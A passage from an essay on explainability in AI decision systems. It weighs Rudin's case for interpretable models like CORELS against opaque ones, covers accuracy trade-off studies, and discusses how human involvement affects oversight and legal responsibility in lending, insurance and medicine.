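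They are more convincing on how explanation relates to testing. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors actually treat. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something medically absurd, its developers can drop the model before running a trial. Developers therefore need to examine explanations first and then test the model in a trial.

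### When a more accurate system leads to worse decisions

Even if only outcomes matter, which Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument, a system's accuracy doesn't determine them, because a person usually decides what to do with its output. In one experiment he cites, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was right 85 per cent of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75 per cent of the time, apparently because they made less effort.

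This shows that accuracy is not enough, but it doesn't show that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that standard methods, such as feature weights and counterfactuals, have brought little or no improvement. He thinks this is because they don't make people understand the system, since people who saw such explanations could predict its outputs no better than people who didn't. He may be right, but his argument is then for better explanations than most organisations can now provide. The exceptions he cites are mostly explanations designed for a particular task, which made the output easier to check.

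An argument based only on outcomes can also support removing people from tasks where the AI performs better than they do, a conclusion Buijsman does not want. In such cases, people working with the AI do worse on average than the AI alone, according to the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

Buijsman's best answer is that decisions also have to improve over time. Someone may accept all the facts a bank used and still think it drew the wrong conclusion from them, but they can't say so without knowing its reasoning. Developers can sometimes diagnose a fault without an explanation, as when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but subtler mistakes are harder to trace from outputs alone.

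In his view, organisations can still use opaque systems if they arrange the work so that people can explain the *decision* without having to explain the system. One health insurer automatically pays the claims that a model scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance. This way, every refusal comes from a person who can give reasons. Another system suggests which tests would reduce uncertainty about sepsis, and the doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results.

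The insurance arrangement can still treat groups of customers unequally. Suppose the model automatically pays 90 per cent of valid claims from one district but only 50 per cent from another. Even if employees treat every remaining claim fairly and give a good reason for each refusal, people in the second district face far more scrutiny. No individual refusal letter would reveal this. The insurer therefore still needs a global explanation of how the model behaves, even though the arrangement removes the need for a local one.

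### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes avoiding the problem by building *interpretable* models, which are restricted to a form that people can understand. Such a model serves as its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful to what the model computes.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors into account, and its maker keeps the calculation secret. On data from one Florida county, an algorithm called CORELS found a list of rules that was about as accurate:

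1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises this total:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

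The designer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Short models also reduce clerical mistakes because staff enter fewer items. If each entry has a 1 per cent chance of error, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 items will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3 per cent of forms with three items.

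A model like this could serve every stage at once. If the bank's alert model were a short list of rules, testers could read all of it, analysts could see which rule had raised an alert, supervisors could count how often each rule applied, and auditors could reapply the rules to a stored record. But the supervisor would still have to know whether the payment feed was working, and a readable rule doesn't prove that a given customer is laundering money. The experiment Ghassemi cited also suggests that people can overlook errors in a model even when they can see its formula.

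Criminals could also read the rules and use them to avoid detection. Rudin replies that if people can game a model, its designers probably built it badly, because improving one's score should require a real improvement. This is a good answer for credit scores, where paying off a debt makes a borrower safer, but a weaker one for money laundering, where a criminal who learns the threshold can keep laundering money by splitting a payment to stay below it.

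The main dispute is whether interpretable models have to be less accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, especially for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the results and correcting the data. In a later review, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her co-authors accept that requiring a model to be extremely small almost always reduces its accuracy.

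Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a test on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models had a limited advantage in accuracy. It also describes a public policy study that found no direct trade-off, and found that interpretable models were not inherently easier for people to explain. These findings from the policy study count against both Rudin and her opponents.

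How much accuracy appears to be lost by using an interpretable model depends on what researchers count as interpretable. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets with a score from 0 to 1. On six of them, the best interpretable model came within 0.02 of the best opaque one or slightly beat it, and on the seventh it trailed by 0.064. But the best interpretable model was usually XNNTab itself, a neural network far more complex than four rules on a page, though its developers class it as fully interpretable. When only decision trees and logistic regression, two much older methods, are counted as interpretable, the largest gap is 0.19.

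Interpretable models can also be slow to train. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer. Rudin thinks the extra time is worthwhile when the stakes are high.

All these comparisons use tables of data. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts a larger gap where the patterns are subtle or each case has many features, as in images. The results also provide little evidence about the language models that drive AI agents, so testers and investigators of those systems can't wait for Rudin's solution.

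Rudin suggests a law that would bar companies from using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A milder rule she proposes would only require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule seems the better place to start, because people could then judge the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability from figures for each case instead of arguing about it in general.

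### Does closer involvement blur responsibility?

Explanations also help to establish who must answer for a mistake. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, claim that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a system and assigning legal responsibility for it. They distinguish three set-ups by how far a person can influence the result, and illustrate them with a route planner:

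| Set-up | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the program finish or stop it | The driver takes the one route on offer or ignores it |
| Endpoint action | Make one real choice at the end | The driver chooses between the fastest and the most fuel-efficient route |
| Involved interaction | Answer repeated questions that change what the program does next | The driver wants to visit a sibling; the program asks when and with whom, and may suggest the train |

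These set-ups don't match the distinction between gates and switches. A clerk who can only sign or block a letter is a gate, but counts as a trivial monitor here because they can't change it. The bank's analyst, who can close or report an alert, performs an endpoint action.

Chiodo and colleagues generally favour involved interaction, since the person can contribute knowledge and notice problems early. But they argue that every answer the person gives opens up new paths for the program, which makes the outcome less predictable, and they equate predictability with explainability. It may then be impossible to tell whether the person or the program caused a failure.

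Even if every step of this argument were correct, it would not establish the claimed trade-off. As a person's involvement grows, their influence increases, but both explaining the system and assigning responsibility become harder. There could be a trade-off if "explainability" meant the understanding a person gains by taking part, which may well grow while outsiders find it harder to assign responsibility. But better records would help outsiders without reducing the participant's understanding, so this trade-off would be avoidable.

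Predicting an outcome is also different from explaining it. Nobody can predict a whole game of chess, but a player with a list of the moves can often explain why White lost. In the mathematical model that Chiodo and colleagues use, the program follows only one path once the person's answers are fixed. Suppose a loan program asks an officer whether the applicant's postcode is relevant, the officer says yes, and the bank refuses the loan. An investigator with the log can rerun the program with "no" and see whether the result changes.

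If "no" leads the program to ask a new question, the investigator still has to guess how the officer would have replied, and a language model adds randomness. Long exchanges can therefore make responsibility harder to assign, but how much harder depends partly on what the organisation records.

Courts can also assign liability without knowing exactly what caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues cite a 2006 British ruling on workers who developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease, so the court made each employer liable in proportion to the worker's exposure there. Chiodo and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI, which further weakens their claim that the trade-off is unavoidable.

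Their warning about scapegoats is more persuasive. The person who made the final choice is easy to identify, even if the designers gave that person little information or time. They point out that the operator in the Tempe crash bore all the criminal liability, although investigators had found serious failings at Uber.

### Where the two sides part

Testing can stand in for explanation only if the tests resemble the conditions of use. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine rather than the disease. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen.

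Average accuracy can hide such a problem. Suppose a tool is right 95 per cent of the time on most scanners, but only 70 per cent of the time on a new scanner that produces a tenth of the images. Its overall accuracy falls only to 92.5 per cent, but its error rate on the new scanner is six times as high as on the others. If the hospital learns the true diagnoses, it can discover this by comparing the scanners, without explaining the model. Explanations are most useful when testers suspect a particular fault, or when the true answers will arrive too late. The evidence on this point therefore supports testing models wherever they are used, with explanations as one of the testers' tools.

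The two sides also disagree about whether people can catch errors. If they can't, explaining each output takes time and may create false confidence, as Ghassemi fears. Experiments support her when the explanation is a heatmap that doctors can't verify, and her opponents when people can check the answer itself. An organisation can find out whether its own staff catch errors by running a trial that includes wrong outputs. If staff miss these errors even with explanations, the organisation can't cite their oversight as a safeguard, and the system has to be safe enough without it.

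Trials cannot settle whether a wronged person is owed an explanation no matter how low the error rate is. Among the philosophers Buijsman discusses, Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to defend their interests. Seth Lazar argues that those who hold power over others through AI owe them an explanation even if the results are good.

Two hypothetical lenders have the same number of applicants. One wrongly refuses 300 people and gives no reasons. The other wrongly refuses 400 people but gives reasons, which 150 of them use to get the decision reversed. That leaves 250 wrong refusals, so the second lender does better even if only outcomes count. If only 50 appeals succeed, 350 wrong refusals remain. Someone who cares only about outcomes will then prefer the first lender, while Vredenburgh or Lazar could still prefer the second. Data on how often appeals succeed would show how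 often this conflict arises, but would not settle which view is right.

Durán and Jongsma answer the argument from autonomy by saying that patients keep control as long as they can choose between treatments. This answer works fairly well in medicine, where the patient can refuse a treatment and usually wants the same result as the doctor. A loan applicant can't overrule the bank, and the bank may be content with a score that is accurate on average even if it is wrong about this applicant. The case for relying on accuracy alone is therefore weaker in lending than in medicine, where its defenders draw most of their examples.
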